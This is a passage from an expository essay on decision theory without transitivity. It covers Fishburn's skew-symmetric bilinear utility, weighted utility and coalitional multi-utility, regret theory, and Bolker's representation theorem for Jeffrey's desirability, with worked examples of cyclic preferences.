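No utility function can represent a cycle, but we can still describe one numerically by assigning a number to each *pair* of options. The agent's preference margin for A over B, written φ(A,B), measures how strongly she prefers A to B. It is positive if she prefers A, negative if she prefers B and zero if she is indifferent, and φ(B,A) = −φ(A,B).

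The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences shows where such margins might come from. Suppose each lump fewer counts 1 in a cup's favour for health. Taste counts for nothing between cups one lump apart, but counts 3 in favour of the sweeter cup when they are two lumps apart. Then φ(A,B) = 1 and φ(B,C) = 1, while φ(C,A) = 3 − 2 = 1. The mathematician Peter Fishburn, who did much to develop theories of this kind, describes a general version in which the margins on each attribute add up to an overall margin. He thinks most decision theorists' aversion to cyclic preferences is unjustified, because reasonable people sometimes have such preferences and the preferences reflect what those people really feel.

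To extend the margins to lotteries, Fishburn's theory averages them over all the ways in which two independent draws could turn out:

φ(p,q) = Σ p(a) q(b) φ(a,b),

where p(a) is the chance that p yields outcome a, q(b) is the chance that q yields b, and the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. The agent prefers p to q exactly when φ(p,q) > 0. For example, the coffee drinker's margin for an even chance of A or C over B is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so she is indifferent.

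A function of this kind is called a skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. It is skew-symmetric because swapping the lotteries changes only the sign, and bilinear because mixing two lotteries mixes their margins over any third lottery in the same proportions. Germain Kreweras described the representation in 1961, and Fishburn gave axioms for it in 1982.

### Fishburn's axioms

The axioms, as stated by Nakamura (2000), in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*, start from strict preference and define indifference as its absence in both directions. This leaves no room for unranked pairs. For all lotteries p, q and r:

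- Continuity: if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then q ~ αp + (1−α)r for some α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Total convexity: if p ≻ q and p ⪰ r, then p is preferred to every mixture of q and r that gives q some chance. The same holds with all the preferences reversed. If p is indifferent to both q and r, it is indifferent to all their mixtures.
- Symmetry: suppose that p ≻ q, q ≻ r, p ≻ r and q ~ ½p + ½r. Then λp + (1−λ)r ~ ½p + ½q exactly when λr + (1−λ)p ~ ½r + ½q.

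Preferences satisfy these three axioms if and only if some SSB function represents them. The function is unique except for its unit, so it makes sense to say that one margin is twice another.

Continuity lets us measure the margins much as von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities. If an agent is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of A and a 3/4 chance of C, then ¼φ(A,B) = ¾φ(B,C), so her margin for A over B is three times her margin for B over C. Expected utility theory would require φ(A,C) to be the sum of these two margins, but in SSB theory it can be any number, including a negative one.

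The symmetry axiom's conditions place q halfway between p and r, and the axiom then requires the scale to be the same from the top as from the bottom. For someone who maximises expected utility, both indifferences hold when λ is 3/4. Without the axiom, φ(p,q) and φ(q,p) would still have opposite signs but might differ in size. According to Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Fishburn was unsure whether to regard symmetry as a convention or a testable hypothesis.

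Two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are missing from the list, transitivity and independence. An agent with a cycle violates both. The coffee drinker prefers A to B, so independence would require her to prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. But her margin for the lottery with A is

¼[φ(A,B) + φ(A,C) + φ(C,B) + φ(C,C)] = ¼(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −¼,

so she prefers the lottery with B.

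Every cycle in SSB theory produces a reversal like this. Suppose that p ≻ q, q ≻ r and r ≻ p, and mix both p and q with r, keeping only a chance λ of the original lottery. The margin between the two mixtures is

λ[λφ(p,q) + (1−λ)(φ(p,r) + φ(r,q))].

Both terms in the inner brackets are negative, so for small λ the whole margin is negative even though p ≻ q. The argument also covers longer cycles, because Nakamura proves that an agent who satisfies continuity and total convexity and has a longer cycle also has a cycle of three lotteries.

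### A lottery that nothing beats

No single cup is best for the coffee drinker, but if she may also choose a lottery over the three cups, some lottery is at least as good for her as every other option.

| Margin for the row over the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Equal chance of A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the average of the other three. The equal lottery ties with every cup, so it also ties with every lottery over the cups, and she prefers none of them to it. For any other lottery over the cups, there is at least one cup she prefers to it.

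In a cycle of three, the unbeaten lottery gives each option a chance proportional to the margin between the other two. If the coffee drinker's sweet tooth is stronger, so that φ(C,A) = 2 while the other margins stay at 1, the lottery gives B a chance of 1/2 and A and C a chance of 1/4 each.

An unbeaten lottery exists whenever the number of outcomes is finite. Suppose two players each choose a lottery, p and q, and the second pays the first φ(p,q). By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss has a value v. This means the first player can choose a lottery that guarantees her at least v on average, and the second can choose one that limits his average payment to v. Here the players have the same choices, and swapping their positions only changes the sign of the payment, so v = −v and v must be zero. The first player's lottery therefore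 has a margin of at least zero over every other lottery. With the coffee drinker's original margins, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the unbeaten lottery gives each outcome a probability of one third.

Brandl and Brandt show that choosing unbeaten lotteries is consistent in a fairly strong sense, provided that whenever some lotteries are available, so are all their mixtures. If the agent chooses a lottery from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu within it that still contains that lottery. If she chooses it from each of two menus, she chooses it from the menu that combines them and all their mixtures. With menus like these, then, consistent choice is possible without transitivity, contrary to a common argument for transitivity. Unbeaten lotteries also give the resolute agent of the money-pump literature a plan to stick to, which Rabinowicz observed she lacks when no member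 of the cycle is worth choosing.

It does not protect her from a trader, however, because the trader decides what to offer. When the coffee drinker holds A and the trader offers only C, she can randomise between the two, but she does best by taking C. Brandl and Brandt point out that a money pump never offers all the options and their mixtures at once. They argue, correctly, that an agent who could choose from the full set would take her best mixture and would not trade it for anything offered later.

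Keeping the lottery is not safe either. After the draw she holds a particular cup, and she would pay to swap it for another. Gustafsson's pump against self-regulating agents starts from this position.

Fishburn also objected, as Brandl and Brandt report, that a money pump uses money, which everyone ranks transitively, to judge preferences that are not transitive. But in SSB theory, a lottery slightly worse than A can take the place of a monetary payment. Let A⁻ be a lottery with a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of B. Then φ(A,A⁻) = 0.01 and φ(A⁻,B) = 0.99, so A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, which is all that the upfront money pump needs.

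### Expected utility and weighted utility

Expected utility theory is the special case in which every margin is a difference between two utilities:

φ(p,q) = u(p) − u(q),

where u(p) is the expected utility of p. The margins around any loop then add up to zero, since each utility appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Around the coffee cycle they add up to 3.

Between expected utility and the full theory lies weighted utility, which the economists Chew and MacCrimmon developed. Each outcome has a weight w as well as a utility u, and

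φ(p,q) = u(p)w(q) − u(q)w(p),

where u(p) and w(p) are averages over the outcomes of p. If the weights are all positive, dividing by w(p)w(q) shows that p ≻ q exactly when u(p)/w(p) > u(q)/w(q). The agent ranks lotteries by a single number, so her preferences are transitive. If all the weights are equal, she maximises expected utility.

Unequal weights can reproduce the Allais preferences. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0 and weight 2, $2,400 has utility 1 and weight 1, and $2,500 has utility 1.05 and weight 1. The extra weight on winning nothing makes a chance of that outcome count for more than its probability.

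| Lottery | u(p) | w(p) | u(p)/w(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400 | 1.0065 | 1.01 | 0.997 |
| 34% chance of $2,400 | 0.34 | 1.66 | 0.205 |
| 33% chance of $2,500 | 0.3465 | 1.67 | 0.207 |

This agent takes the certain $2,400 in Allais's original choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the modified one, as many people do.

Fishburn proved in 1983 that SSB preferences are transitive exactly when they have a weighted utility representation, with weights that are positive except possibly for the best or worst lotteries. If indifference is transitive (p ~ r whenever p ~ q and q ~ r), then strict preference is too.

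Nakamura assumes only that there are no cycles, which in most cases is also enough for a weighted utility representation. The exception arises when some lottery ties with every other, as happens with the coffee drinker who doesn't worry about sugar. Her margins are φ(C,A) = 1 and φ(A,B) = φ(B,C) = 0, so B, the cup with two lumps, ties with everything. Her SSB preferences contain no cycle, but her indifference is intransitive.

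The condition on the weights is essential. In Nakamura's example, A, B and C have utilities −2, 1 and 1 and weights −1, −1 and 1. The formula gives φ(A,B) = 3, φ(B,C) = 2 and φ(C,A) = 1, which is a cycle. The unbeaten lottery gives A, B and C chances of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Its average utility and average weight are both zero, so the ratio that would rank it against the others is undefined.

### Keeping independence

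SSB theory can describe cycles only by giving up independence, which some people find harder to give up than transitivity. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) keep independence and work out what remains of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem when they drop any or all of the other axioms. Their most general theorem assumes only independence and reflexivity (every lottery is ranked at least as high as itself).

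The theorem applies to lotteries over any separable metric space of outcomes, which includes any finite set. A relation ⪰ over these lotteries is reflexive and satisfies independence if and only if there is a collection of nonempty convex sets of continuous, bounded utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ⪰ q exactly when every set in the collection contains a function u with E(u,p) ≥ E(u,q).

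Here E(u,p) is the expected value of u under p, and a set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two members. Hara and colleagues suggest thinking of each function as one of the agent's "selves" and each set as a coalition. The agent ranks p at least as high as q when no coalition is unanimous in strictly favouring q.

Adding axioms restricts the form the collection can take. The last three rows assume that the outcomes form a compact space, as any finite set does.

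| Axioms added to independence and reflexivity | Form of the collection |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two sets have a function in common |
| Completeness, continuity and acyclicity | All the sets have a function in common |
| Transitivity and continuity | Each set contains a single function |
| Completeness, transitivity and continuity | There is one set, with one function in it |

The gap between the first two rows leaves room for cycles. If preferences are complete, the agent strictly prefers p to q exactly when some coalition is unanimous in strictly favouring p. Take three selves with these utilities:

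| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| u₂ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| u₃ | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose there are three coalitions, each consisting of a different pair of selves and all the weighted averages of that pair. Any two coalitions share a self, so preferences are complete, but no function belongs to all three. The coalition of u₁ and u₃ favours A over B, that of u₁ and u₂ favours B over C, and that of u₂ and u₃ favours C over A. So A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, which is also the result of a majority vote among the selves on each pair.

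This agent also prefers an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C, as independence requires. However, no lottery over the three options is unbeaten. Any lottery gives at least one option a positive chance, and the cycle contains another option she prefers to it. Independence implies that she prefers the lottery that results from replacing the first option with the second and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, she prefers a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C to an equal chance of all three. The argument does not depend on the particular utilities, so an agent who satisfies independence has no unbeaten lottery whenever every available option belongs to a cycle.

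The same trade-off appears when several such agents play a game. Fishburn and Rosenthal proved in 1986 that a game with finitely many players and actions always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if the players have SSB preferences. *Coalitional strategic games* studies players who satisfy independence but may have cyclic preferences. An equilibrium exists if each player has only two pure strategies, but with more strategies the existence results need extra conditions, because even a single player whose three strategies form a cycle has no best mixture.

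SSB preferences remain useful to economists for this reason. For instance, *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) proves that a pseudo-market, in which people use artificial budgets to buy chances of receiving goods, has an equilibrium whatever SSB preferences they have.

### Cycles among uncertain prospects

One can also weaken transitivity without dropping it. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, do this for agents who don't know the probabilities. (This is Kensei Nakamura, not the Yutaka Nakamura who studied SSB preferences.) Each agent has one utility function and a collection of sets of probability distributions, and ranks f at least as high as g when, in at least one of the sets, every distribution gives f at least as high an expected utility as g.

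The weakened axiom requires transitivity only when the first and last options are unambiguous. If x and y do not depend on unknown probabilities, and x ⪰ f and f ⪰ y, then x ⪰ y. This rules out an agent who ranks a bet at least as high as a sure $200 but no higher than a sure $100. Nakamura and Yanagita show that the axiom holds exactly when any two of an agent's sets of distributions overlap. If there are only two states of the world, adding completeness makes the agent an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

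With three states, she can satisfy both conditions and still have cyclic preferences. For example, she might prefer one bet to another when it pays more in at least two of the three states. This rule fits the theory if utility is proportional to money and each of her sets contains all the distributions over a different pair of states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $3 | $2 | $1 |
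| Bet 2 | $2 | $1 | $3 |
| Bet 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 |

Suppose an agent prefers Bet 1 to Bet 2, Bet 2 to Bet 3, and Bet 3 to Bet 1, yet is indifferent between each bet and $2 for certain. She would price every bet at $2, so only direct comparisons between bets would reveal the cycle.

Fishburn has a similar example in which the agent does have definite probabilities. Four acts pay different prizes in four states, and the agent gives each state a probability of 1/4.

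| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| f₂ | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| f₃ | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| f₄ | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

f₁ pays $1,000 more than f₂ in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. The same is true of f₂ compared with f₃, f₃ with f₄, and f₄ with f₁. If the agent cares more about the three small gains than about the one large loss, she prefers f₁ to f₂, f₂ to f₃, f₃ to f₄, and f₄ to f₁. If she cares more about the large loss, the cycle runs the other way.

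Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden put forward in 1982 and David Bell also developed, gives a psychological reason for such preferences. On this interpretation, φ(a,b) measures how the agent would feel about getting a when she could have had b, including her regret if b is better and her satisfaction at having chosen well if a is better. When the outcomes of two lotteries are independent, regret theory coincides with SSB theory.

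In Fishburn's example they are not independent, because the state that determines what she gets also determines what she would have got. As lotteries, the four acts are identical, and the SSB theory of lotteries makes her indifferent among them. To describe the cycle, one has to compare the acts state by state. The model of Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, does this. An act f assigns a lottery f(s) to each state s. Their axioms imply that there are an SSB function φ and a probability measure π such that

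f ≻ g exactly when ∫ φ(f(s), g(s)) dπ(s) > 0.

With finitely many states, the integral is a sum of margins, each weighted by its state's probability. If φ is a difference of expected utilities, this reduces to the traditional model of Ramsey and Savage.

The axioms here derive the agent's own probabilities from her preferences, even if those preferences are cyclic. Fishburn's *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) obtains a similar representation from Savage's axioms by weakening the requirement that preferences form an ordering and adding a dominance principle as an explicit axiom.

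We can still find the agent's probabilities when her preferences are cyclic, because doing so requires only two prizes. Suppose one bet pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and another pays $100 if it is windy and nothing otherwise. If both or neither happen, the bets pay the same and the margin is zero. The overall margin for the bet on rain is therefore φ($100, $0) multiplied by the difference between the probabilities of rain and wind. She prefers the bet on whichever she thinks more likely, and these preferences cannot form a cycle because they follow the order of the probabilities. The method requires attaching the same two prizes to any event. Savage's acts allow this by construction, but the propositions of Jeffrey–Bolker theory do not.

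## How Jeffrey–Bolker theory derives probability and utility from preference

To compare the chances of rain and wind, we offered the agent $100 on each. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, "it will rain and I will get $100" is a proposition she can rank, but its place in her ranking depends on everything else she would expect if it were true. The theory doesn't guarantee that there is a prize that is equally good whatever event we attach it to. We therefore have to derive her probabilities from how she ranks propositions against their disjunctions, such as "A or B".

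### What the agent ranks

*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds where it is true. "Not A" is the set of all the other worlds, and "A or B" combines the worlds of A with those of B. Two propositions are contraries if they cannot both be true. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means the collection contains the negation of each member and the disjunction of any two. The agent ranks them all except the impossible proposition, which is true in no world.

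Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions of this kind. One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that a swimmer might get cramp and drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely that is. Savage needs outcomes whose value does not depend on the agent's beliefs, and these are hard to find.

Bolker's version of the theory has none, because he assumes that the algebra is atomless. However detailed a proposition is, one can always divide it into two contraries that are more detailed still. No proposition describes a single world completely. Bolker also assumes that the algebra is complete, so that it contains the disjunction of any set of its members, even an infinite one. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of preferences.)

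*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses the algebra's fine detail in an example where an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first they consider only fighting over it or dividing it. Then they notice that "we divide the orange" covers several possibilities, including one that suits them both, where the arborist gets the seeds and the baker gets the rind. The full algebra already contains these more detailed propositions, so one can model the discovery as a move from a coarse part of it to a finer one.

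Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its desirability. If A₁ and A₂ are contraries, then

des(A₁ or A₂) = [P(A₁)des(A₁) + P(A₂)des(A₂)] / [P(A₁) + P(A₂)],

where P is the agent's probability. Suppose "I swim and don't get cramp" (A₁) has probability 0.3 and desirability 10, while "I swim and get cramp" (A₂) has probability 0.1 and desirability −50. "I swim" is the disjunction of the two, so its desirability is (3 − 5)/0.4 = −5. Dividing by 0.4, the probability that she swims, makes this the expected utility *given* that she swims.

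The proposition's desirability doesn't depend on how we divide it up. If cramp is equally likely to be mild, with desirability −10, or severe, with desirability −90, the calculation becomes (3 − 0.5 − 4.5)/0.4, which is still −5. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this partition invariance and thinks every theory of rational choice needs it. Savage's formula lacks it, and is sure to give the right answer only if the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, but people rarely describe their decisions in that much detail.

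### Bolker's axioms

So far we have assumed the probabilities and desirabilities. To derive them, we start from preferences alone and impose four axioms:

1. Ordering: preferences are complete and transitive.
2. Averaging: if A and B are contraries and A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B. If A ~ B, then "A or B" is indifferent to both.
3. Impartiality: suppose that A, B and C are contraries of one another, that A ~ B, that C is not indifferent to them, and that (A or C) ~ (B or C). Then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D that is contrary to both A and B.
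4. Continuity: suppose that a sequence of propositions grows or shrinks towards A, and that B ≻ A ≻ C. Then from some point on, every proposition in the sequence also ranks between B and C.

Averaging is the easiest axiom to accept. If a swim without cramp is better than a swim with cramp, a swim that might or might not involve cramp should rank between them.

Impartiality concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B both have desirability 10, and A has probability 0.2. We combine each with a third proposition and compare the results. Let C have probability 0.1 and desirability −20, and let D have probability 0.2 and desirability 40.

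| | Combined with C | Combined with D |
|---|---|---|
| A, probability 0.2 | (2 − 2)/0.3 = 0 | (2 + 8)/0.4 = 25 |
| B, if its probability is 0.2 | (2 − 2)/0.3 = 0 | (2 + 8)/0.4 = 25 |
| B, if its probability is 0.3 | (3 − 2)/0.4 = 2.5 | (3 + 8)/0.5 = 22 |

If A and B are equally probable, the two disjunctions have the same value. If B is more probable, the value of its disjunction is closer to 10, whether the third proposition is worse or better. So we can find out whether A and B are equally probable by asking whether she prefers one disjunction to the other. The axiom requires this test to give the same result whatever third proposition we use, provided she isn't indifferent between it and the other two.

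The reason for thinking that the test detects equal probability is that the desirability of a disjunction is a weighted average. Broome finds this unsatisfactory because the axioms are supposed to establish that fact. He adds that Savage has the same problem. Savage tests whether two events are equally probable by offering a better prize on one and a worse prize on the other, then swapping the prizes, and he needs an axiom to ensure that the choice of prizes makes no difference. In his slides for *The Logic of Decision*, a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) more bluntly describes impartiality as a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

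### From a ranking to numbers

Bolker's theorem is that, if preferences over a complete, atomless algebra satisfy the axioms, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure V such that

A ⪰ B exactly when V(A)/P(A) ≥ V(B)/P(B).

A measure assigns numbers that add up over incompatible propositions, and a signed measure may assign negative numbers. The desirability of A is V(A)/P(A), so V(A) is A's desirability multiplied by its probability. The full proof is in Bolker (1966), *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, and Bolker gives a non-technical account in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. The outline below follows that account but fills in some of the reasoning to show where the proof uses transitivity.

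**Levels.** We first group propositions into levels, with the agent indifferent between all propositions in a level, and put the levels in order. This uses transitivity twice. Without it, A ~ B and B ~ C would not guarantee that A and C share a level, and even if the levels existed, a cycle would prevent us from ordering them. Adrian Piper's *The Concept of a Genuine Preference* also presents the Jeffrey–Bolker argument as starting from a transitive weak preference. We can then label the levels with numbers x, with higher numbers for better propositions.

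Any proposition X has a level, x, in the preference ranking. If A ranks above X, and a proposition C that is incompatible with A ranks below X, then "A or C" may rank exactly level with X. In that case, C balances A at x. If C also balances B at x, we can say that A and B have the same weight at x.

This makes sense only if the choice of counterweight doesn't matter. Suppose that C balances both A and B, that D balances A, and that all four are contraries. Then "A or D" and "B or C" are both indifferent to X. By transitivity they are indifferent to each other, so by averaging the disjunction of all four is also indifferent to X. We can also build that disjunction from "A or C", which is indifferent to X, and "B or D". If "B or D" ranked above or below X, averaging would put the whole disjunction on the same side of X. So "B or D" is indifferent to X, which means that D balances B. The argument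 relies on transitivity whenever it compares two of these disjunctions by way of X.

Assuming continuity and an atomless algebra, Bolker obtains a signed measure Jₓ for each preference level x. It is negative for propositions ranked above x, positive for those below and zero for those at x. *Subjective inference* (2025) proves a related result about comparisons of probability. The usual axioms for these comparisons include monotonicity, which requires an event to be at least as probable as any event it contains. Without monotonicity, the remaining axioms still yield a measure that is unique up to scale, but it may take negative values.

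For each proposition A, Jₓ(A) increases with x and is zero only at A's own level. Ordering propositions by these zeros joins the levels and reproduces the agent's ranking. Transitivity matters here too, because it ensures that a proposition above one level is also above every lower level.

**Impartiality.** Averaging and continuity alone leave the measures at different levels only loosely related. Suppose, however, that A and B are indifferent to each other and that "A or C" is level with "B or C". Then A and B have the same weight at that level. By impartiality, we could replace C with any suitable D, so they also have the same weight at every other level we can reach in this way. Bolker proves that impartiality holds exactly when all the measures are combinations of just two. We can then choose the labels and scales so that

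Jₓ(A) = xP(A) − V(A),

and P and V are the measures in the theorem.

The swimmer's numbers fit this formula. At x = −5, the swim without cramp has weight −5 × 0.3 − 3 = −4.5, and the swim with cramp has weight −5 × 0.1 + 5 = 4.5. The weights sum to zero, so the desirability of the swim is −5.

Almost every step of the proof therefore uses transitivity, and dropping it would remove the levels on which the rest depends. The theorem's conclusion also implies transitivity, since ratios of numbers cannot form a cycle. Impartiality is easier to isolate. Bolker compared it to the parallel postulate in geometry and asked decision theorists to look for an interesting theory in which the measures need three dimensions instead of two.

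### More than one probability

The theorem does not determine P and V uniquely. According to Bolker's uniqueness theorem, another pair P′ and V′ represents the same preferences if and only if

V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP,

where ad − bc > 0, cV(T) + d = 1 for the necessary proposition T, and cV(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every A in the ranking. Desirability then changes by a fractional linear transformation:

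des′(A) = [a·des(A) + b] / [c·des(A) + d].

The first condition preserves the order of preference, and the other two ensure that P′ is a probability measure that gives every proposition in the ranking positive probability. If c = 0, the transformation changes only the zero point and unit of desirability, as in von Neumann–Morgenstern theory. Otherwise, the probabilities change too.

Suppose the swimmer gives "I don't swim" a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of 10/3, so that T has desirability zero. Setting a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.01 gives a second description of her.

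| | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swim without cramp | 0.3 | 10 | 0.33 | 9.09 |
| Don't swim | 0.6 | 3.33 | 0.62 | 3.23 |
| Swim | 0.4 | −5 | 0.38 | −5.26 |
| Swim with cramp | 0.1 | −50 | 0.05 | −100 |

Both descriptions rank all propositions in the same order, provided that none has an original desirability of −100 or less. But in the second description she thinks cramp is half as likely and twice as bad, and we cannot tell from her preferences which description is right.

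They do settle some questions about her beliefs. If two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The impartiality test covers this case. But the transformation can reverse which of a good and a bad proposition is more likely. A proposition with desirability 10 and probability 0.08 is less likely than cramp in the first description, but more likely in the second, where its probability is 0.088.

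The probabilities are unique if desirability has no upper or lower bound, because any c other than zero would then make some probability negative. (London and Mohseni describe desirability as fixed up to its zero and unit, which in general is true only in this case.) Broome sees no reason to rule out unbounded desirabilities here. Other theories exclude them because they would allow someone to construct a gamble with infinite utility, as in the St Petersburg paradox, but constructing one requires attaching chosen probabilities to outcomes. Joyce thinks a rational agent's preferences should always be bounded, partly because of the same paradox, and so expects the probabilities usually to be ambiguous.

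Joyce objects to the idea that preferences must determine beliefs, but he does not think the ambiguity is a reason to abandon the theory. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely, and it would be strange if someone could form more opinions just by wanting things more strongly. Joyce therefore adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is in them. If that ranking satisfies its own axioms and fits her preferences in the right way, P is unique.

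This seems right as an account of belief, but it means that the approach only partly derives probability from preference. One commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposed going further by skipping the representation theorem and taking the laws of probability and the desirability formula as axioms. That is simpler, but it assumes the probabilities and desirabilities we were trying to derive.

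### Disjunctions and mixtures

Averaging resembles the independence axiom of von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, which also implies that a combination of two things ranks between them. But a lottery can mix a swim with cramp and a swim without it in any proportion, whereas the disjunction "I swim" combines them one to three, because the swimmer thinks cramp is a third as likely as no cramp. Her actual beliefs fix this proportion, so she can't be asked to rank a combination of the same two propositions at even odds.

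Broome concludes that averaging is much weaker than independence, which is true of averaging alone. But when impartiality is added, the agent evaluates every proposition by an expected utility, so the two axioms together do much of what independence does in the older theory.

She can also find substitutes for some of the missing mixtures. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, the atomless algebra lets us divide "I swim and don't get cramp" into three mutually exclusive propositions, each with probability 0.1 and desirability 10. The disjunction of one of these with "I swim and get cramp" has desirability (1 − 5)/0.2 = −20, the same as an even mixture. Using only part of one proposition changes the proportion without changing any probabilities. This may be what Bolker had in mind when he called impartiality a disguise for gambles. But the construction assumes P and V, so an agent whose preferences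 violate the axioms cannot use it at the outset.

### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework by appealing to two requirements. Richness requires a model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about herself. Austerity requires it to include only what she thinks possible. Savage's theory violates Richness by leaving out her probabilities for her own acts, and it violates Austerity by including acts she thinks impossible.

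Lotteries can violate austerity too. Broome's example is a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss cannot determine the weather, so to rank this gamble the agent has to imagine a world with different causal relations. Jeffrey regarded the absence of such gambles as the main advantage of his theory. Their absence also explains why the theory determines probabilities less tightly than other theories, which get their extra precision from preferences over such gambles.

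Some rival theories require even stranger options. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, criticises Fishburn's theory of conditional utility for assuming that, for any two events, some act could make up for the difference between them. If one event were an asteroid destroying all life within five minutes and the other were a thousand years of peace and prosperity, there would have to be an act that the agent would rather perform given the asteroid than given the peace. Bolker's theorem does not require such an act. Its main structural assumptions are completeness and an atomless algebra, and Joyce thinks both are plausible if we require only that the agent's attitudes could be extended to meet them.

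The advantage over older theories may be smaller than Jeffrey supposed. Frank Ramsey's method from the 1920s also derives probabilities from preferences, and *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* argues that it can be interpreted in a way that escapes Jeffrey's objection. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggested that Savage's theory could also be rich if one stretched the meanings of "state", "act" and "consequence".

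Austerity has its own drawbacks. If A ≻ B and B had probability zero, the formula would make "A or B" exactly as desirable as A, contrary to averaging. Every proposition in the ranking must therefore have positive probability. But suppose a physical constant could take any value in some range. The agent may give each exact value probability zero and still think one of them is correct. She can rank propositions that place the constant within an interval, but not one that gives its exact value, even though she can consider it. In this case, the theory's form of austerity conflicts with richness.

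Acts raise a similar difficulty. Once an agent is certain that she will do A, every alternative has probability zero, so she can no longer say which alternative was second best. Joyce points out that people often make such comparisons when they justify what they did. He proposes extending Bolker's framework with conditional probabilities that remain defined even when the condition has probability zero.

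### Good news and good decisions

The best-known objection concerns causation. Suppose you and your twin each choose whether to act nicely or nastily, and you care only about your own payoff.

| Your payoff | Twin acts nicely | Twin acts nastily |
|---|---|---|
| You act nicely | 5 | 0 |
| You act nastily | 7 | 1 |

You and your twin think so alike that, whichever act you choose, you give a probability of 0.9 to her choosing the same one. The desirability of acting nicely is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and that of acting nastily is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, so if you choose the more desirable act, you act nicely. Yet your choice has no effect on your twin, and you get more by acting nastily whatever she does.

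Causal decision theorists conclude that the theory confuses evidence with causes. Acting nicely is evidence that your twin will too, but it doesn't cause your twin to do so. Broome applies the same reasoning to a worker deciding whether to join a union. If she joins, other people like her probably will too, so joining has a high desirability. But if they join and she doesn't, she gets the benefits of their membership without paying dues.

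Broome accepts that this may be a serious objection to a theory of decision, but replies that we can read Jeffrey–Bolker theory as a theory of valuation. You would have reason to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nicely, because your twin would probably act nicely too. In that sense it would be better for you if you acted nicely, even if you ought to act nastily. Valuations have to guide decisions eventually, but Broome sees no reason why the connection must be immediate.

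Joyce reaches a similar position, although he is a causal decision theorist and rejects Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts. He thinks causal decision theory needs Jeffrey's account of desire. The two theories can use the same formula for desirability, but they evaluate an act with different probabilities. Jeffrey's theory uses the agent's probabilities given the news that she performs the act, while causal decision theory uses her probabilities on the supposition that she brings it about. Joyce's 1999 theorem gives both theories a common foundation in the style of Bolker's.

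On the valuational reading, A ≻ B means that the agent would rather learn that A is true than learn that B is. She can have this preference about tomorrow's weather, which she cannot choose. The preference does not imply that she would pay to replace B with A, or that she would choose A if she could.

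## What remains of Jeffrey–Bolker theory without transitivity

On that reading, the coffee drinker can have cyclic preferences about news. Let a, b and c be the propositions that she will drink the cup with one, two and three lumps, and suppose she is certain that she will drink exactly one of the cups. She would rather learn a than b, b than c, and c than a. Jeffrey's theory gives each proposition a single desirability, so it cannot represent this cycle.

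Nobody seems to have published a theorem on what happens if we drop transitivity and keep completeness, averaging, impartiality and continuity. Fishburn, whose theories of cyclic preference concern lotteries and Savage's acts, observed that cycles had been studied a lot in voting theory but very little in the theory of individual decisions. More recent work on Jeffrey–Bolker theory has addressed other questions. For example, London and Mohseni extend it to agents who refine their values. But two constructions answer much of the question about transitivity, and their proofs are short enough to give in full.

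### Propositions as arrows

In Bolker's theorem, A ⪰ B exactly when V(A)/P(A) ≥ V(B)/P(B), where V is probability times desirability. Since P is positive, we can multiply both sides by P(A)P(B). Then A ≻ B exactly when

Φ(A,B) = V(A)P(B) − V(B)P(A) > 0.

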